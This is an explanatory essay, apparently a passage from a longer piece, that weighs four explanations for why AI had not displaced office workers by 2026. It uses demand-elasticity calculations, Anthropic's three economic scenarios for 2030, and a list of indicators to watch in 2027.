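The history of the computer, like that of the electric motor, suggests that a new technology can take years to affect the economy. According to SIEPR, firms bought personal computers throughout the 1980s, but the returns didn't show up in economic statistics until the late 1990s. Firms seem to be at a similarly early stage with AI. In the Census Bureau's data, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their number of employees, and as many report gains as losses.

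Clerical work fits this explanation better than it fits McCrory's. Receptionists use AI far less than their exposure score would suggest, even though a model that can mark up a contract can probably book appointments. This is probably because nobody has connected the model to the appointment system or decided who is responsible when it double-books a patient.

OpenAI's researchers need no permission from a cautious client, yet in October they still had to step in on more than half of their agents' longer assignments. Slow institutions can't explain that, and it looks like a limit on the agents' ability. Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and when they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results outright.

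How long slow reorganization can delay displacement depends partly on competition from new firms. An established law firm may take ten years to reorganize around AI, but a new firm can use it from the start. If the new firm can do the same work for half the price, the old firm will have less than ten years to adapt.

### Growing demand for cheaper work

Torsten Slok of Apollo has revived an idea from the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient. If AI makes legal or accounting work cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that employment stays steady or grows. Amodei used the same idea in May when he said that people who do the last 10% of a job become ten times as productive.

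Whether that saves the jobs depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose labor is the only cost, and competition passes every saving on to the customer. Then

jobs after ÷ jobs before = A^(ε − 1)

where A is the factor by which output per worker rises, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales grow when the price falls by 1%.

| Elasticity (ε) | Jobs left if each worker produces 10% more | Jobs left if each worker produces ten times as much |
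| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 95% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 105% | 316% |

When productivity gains are small, the elasticity of demand has little effect on the number of jobs. With Amodei's tenfold gain, it makes the difference between losing two-thirds of the jobs and tripling them. The elasticity must also differ a lot between services. A company that has to file one set of audited accounts a year won't file two because the price has halved, but someone who could never afford a lawyer might hire one at the lower price.

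SIEPR cites a study by Ramp's economists in which employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers grew faster than postings for other occupations over the past year. Both results fit the idea that making work cheaper creates more of it. But firms that are already growing have more money to spend on AI, and an adopter can grow by taking customers from a rival that then shrinks. In Denmark, the central bank's economists found instead that small adopters fell behind their earlier trend.

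Timing is also a problem, because customers and workers need time to adjust, as Lichtenberg observed, and Amodei says that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology of its kind. If a firm automates most of a job in one year but customers take five years to discover that they want ten times as much of the work, workers face several bad years in between.

Customers buying more as prices fall may eventually be the main reason office workers keep their jobs, but it isn't needed to explain why AI hadn't displaced them by 2026. American workers report that AI saves them about 2% of their hours. An ordinary year's economic growth creates enough extra work to absorb that, even if lower prices don't increase demand.

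### Job losses that are still to come

The last explanation is that AI will displace office workers, but the effect hasn't reached the statistics yet. This was Amodei's position in June and, it seems, in November. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) warned that AI could become a general substitute for human labor, with effects that many people would find hard to absorb. Anthropic sells AI, but people who don't sell it hold similar views. For *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, Platformer interviewed Molly Kinder, who has led a project on generative AI and work at the Brookings Institution. She expects a long and hard "messy middle" to follow today's mostly intact labor market.

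Anthropic's economists tried to work out what such a future would require. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the US economy up to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They attach no probabilities to the results, which they say aren't predictions.

The model divides workers into those in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and everyone else. AI can affect only the cognitive group. When AI takes over part of their work, some of them have to look for jobs in other occupations, and unemployment rises if they lose jobs faster than other employers can hire them.

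| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that use where AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
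| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupations. In the modest scenario it is as hard as it was in the 2010s, while in the extreme one it is much harder, partly because so many people are trying at once.

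The starting point is the same in each. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can affect 14% of all work and that people use it for a tenth of that. From there, each share follows an S-shaped curve to its 2030 value. The formula for the curves makes it possible to estimate how much work AI would be doing alone in August 2027, when Suleyman's 18 months run out. Cognitive occupations have 62.4% of workers, so

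share of cognitive work automated = (can affect × used × AI alone) ÷ 0.624

| Cognitive work that AI does alone (calculated) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2027 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Start of 2030 | 3% | 14% | 43% |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says its extreme scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. Even in that scenario, AI is nowhere near doing most office work alone in August 2027, and it still does less than half in 2030. Suleyman's forecast is therefore far more aggressive than the most extreme scenario modeled by Anthropic, a rival AI company. The comparison isn't exact, because the cognitive group also includes workers he didn't name, such as teachers and nurses, but excluding them wouldn't raise the share from 7% to a majority.

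The delay explanation is hard to test because, in the same numbers, almost all the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues say that today's quiet labor market is equally consistent with a future in which the effects stay small and one in which something extreme is just beginning.

Displacement might also show up in pay instead of unemployment, so someone watching only the unemployment rate could miss it. In the main version of the extreme scenario, employers each year close half the gap between actual wages and the wages the market would support, and cognitive workers end up earning 11.5% less than they would have without AI. If wages adjust immediately, their unemployment rate stays at 2.6% but their pay falls by more than 42%. If wages hardly adjust, pay holds up but 24% of them are unemployed.

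The model leaves out recessions, robots and any loss of pay when a worker changes occupation. It also sorts workers into just two very broad groups. In the plain-language version, Anthropic suggests nursing as a less exposed job for displaced programmers, although the model counts nurses as cognitive workers.

Some of the outside economists who read a draft raised a more important objection, that exposed occupations might not shrink at all. The model more or less assumes that they will. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when AI makes a task cheaper, a smaller share of total spending goes to it. Slok's argument holds only if that share grows for at least some kinds of office work. Published estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1, the value at which the share stays the same. Economists who expect growing demand and those who expect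 displacement therefore disagree partly about the value of this elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

The idea that job losses are delayed also depends on one of the other explanations, because something must be causing the delay, whether that is unreliable models, firms that are slow to change or customers who want more work done. The main disagreement is over whether that obstacle will last.

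### Right about capability, wrong about jobs

The assumptions in Anthropic's model are separate numbers, and a forecaster can get one right and the others wrong. Take someone who correctly predicts the extreme scenario's capability, with AI able to affect half of all work by 2030, and who assumes that use and autonomy will follow. That person expects AI to do 43% of cognitive work alone. If people use AI for only 20% of what it can do, and let it work alone half the time, the true figure is

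(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ 0.624 ≈ 8%

The forecast was exactly right about the technology, but its estimate of automation was more than five times too high. Predicting jobs from automation adds another source of error, because employment also depends on how much more work customers want.

Altman's mistake was probably of this kind. Todd's scoring suggests that AI company leaders judged the pace of progress better than almost anyone, but knowing how good next year's model will be is little help in predicting whether an insurance company in Ohio will let it settle claims. These leaders also spend their days with software engineers, who took up AI faster than nearly every other profession.

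Someone who predicted no job losses in 2026 because they expected AI to be weak was right about jobs for the wrong reason. A good record on employment so far therefore doesn't show that a forecaster understands what has been holding displacement back, which matters when judging their forecasts for 2027.

The public seems to distinguish quite well between what AI can do and how much people will use it. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals by 2030 on six of eight tasks in a list ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, but thought people would use it for only 40% of what it could do. When entered into the model, the typical answers imply a fall of about 4% in cognitive employment.

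If, as Todd found, the developments company leaders forecast take one to three times as long as they say, Suleyman's 18 months become roughly 18 to 54, and automation of "most tasks" would arrive between August 2027 and August 2030. Those dates are probably too early, since Todd mainly scored forecasts of what AI can do. The delay should be longer for reading B, in which AI does most of the tasks and no person takes part.

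### What to watch for in 2027

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on. Each explanation would gain from a different observation:

| Explanation | Observation in 2027 that would favor it |
| --- | --- |
| Gaps in ability | Experts still get much better results from the newest models than beginners do on the same tasks |
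| Slow organizations | Firms founded around AI do the same work with far fewer people than established firms that use the same models |
| Growing demand | The price of an office service falls sharply, sales rise at least as much, and the hours people work on it hold steady |
| Delayed job losses | Unemployment in the most exposed quarter of occupations doubles, while it barely changes in the rest |

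If beginners began to match experts when using the newest models, those models would no longer depend on a knowledgeable user, and firms that still kept people on the work would need another reason to do so. Comparing new and old firms holds the technology constant, so a large difference in staffing would suggest that the cause is how firms organize themselves. The comparison would have to account for the type of client, because a young firm may have fewer staff only because it takes on easier clients.

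Prices are the clearest way to identify growing demand. If AI isn't good enough, or firms aren't using it, there is no reason for the price of a contract review to collapse. Slok expects steady employment, but steady employment at steady prices would count against his explanation.

Fortune (2026) reported a calculation by Anthropic researchers that a rise in unemployment from 3% to 6% in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI would be clearly detectable, and compared it to the financial crisis, when the national rate went from 5% to 10%. No such rise has appeared so far. SIEPR found that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

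This last test can support the claim that the losses are coming but can't really refute it. A doubling in 2027 would be strong evidence that they had been coming, and it would be faster than Anthropic's substantial scenario, in which cognitive unemployment reaches only 4.5% by 2030. After another quiet year, Amodei could still say that they are coming, because his latest timetable runs to late 2031.
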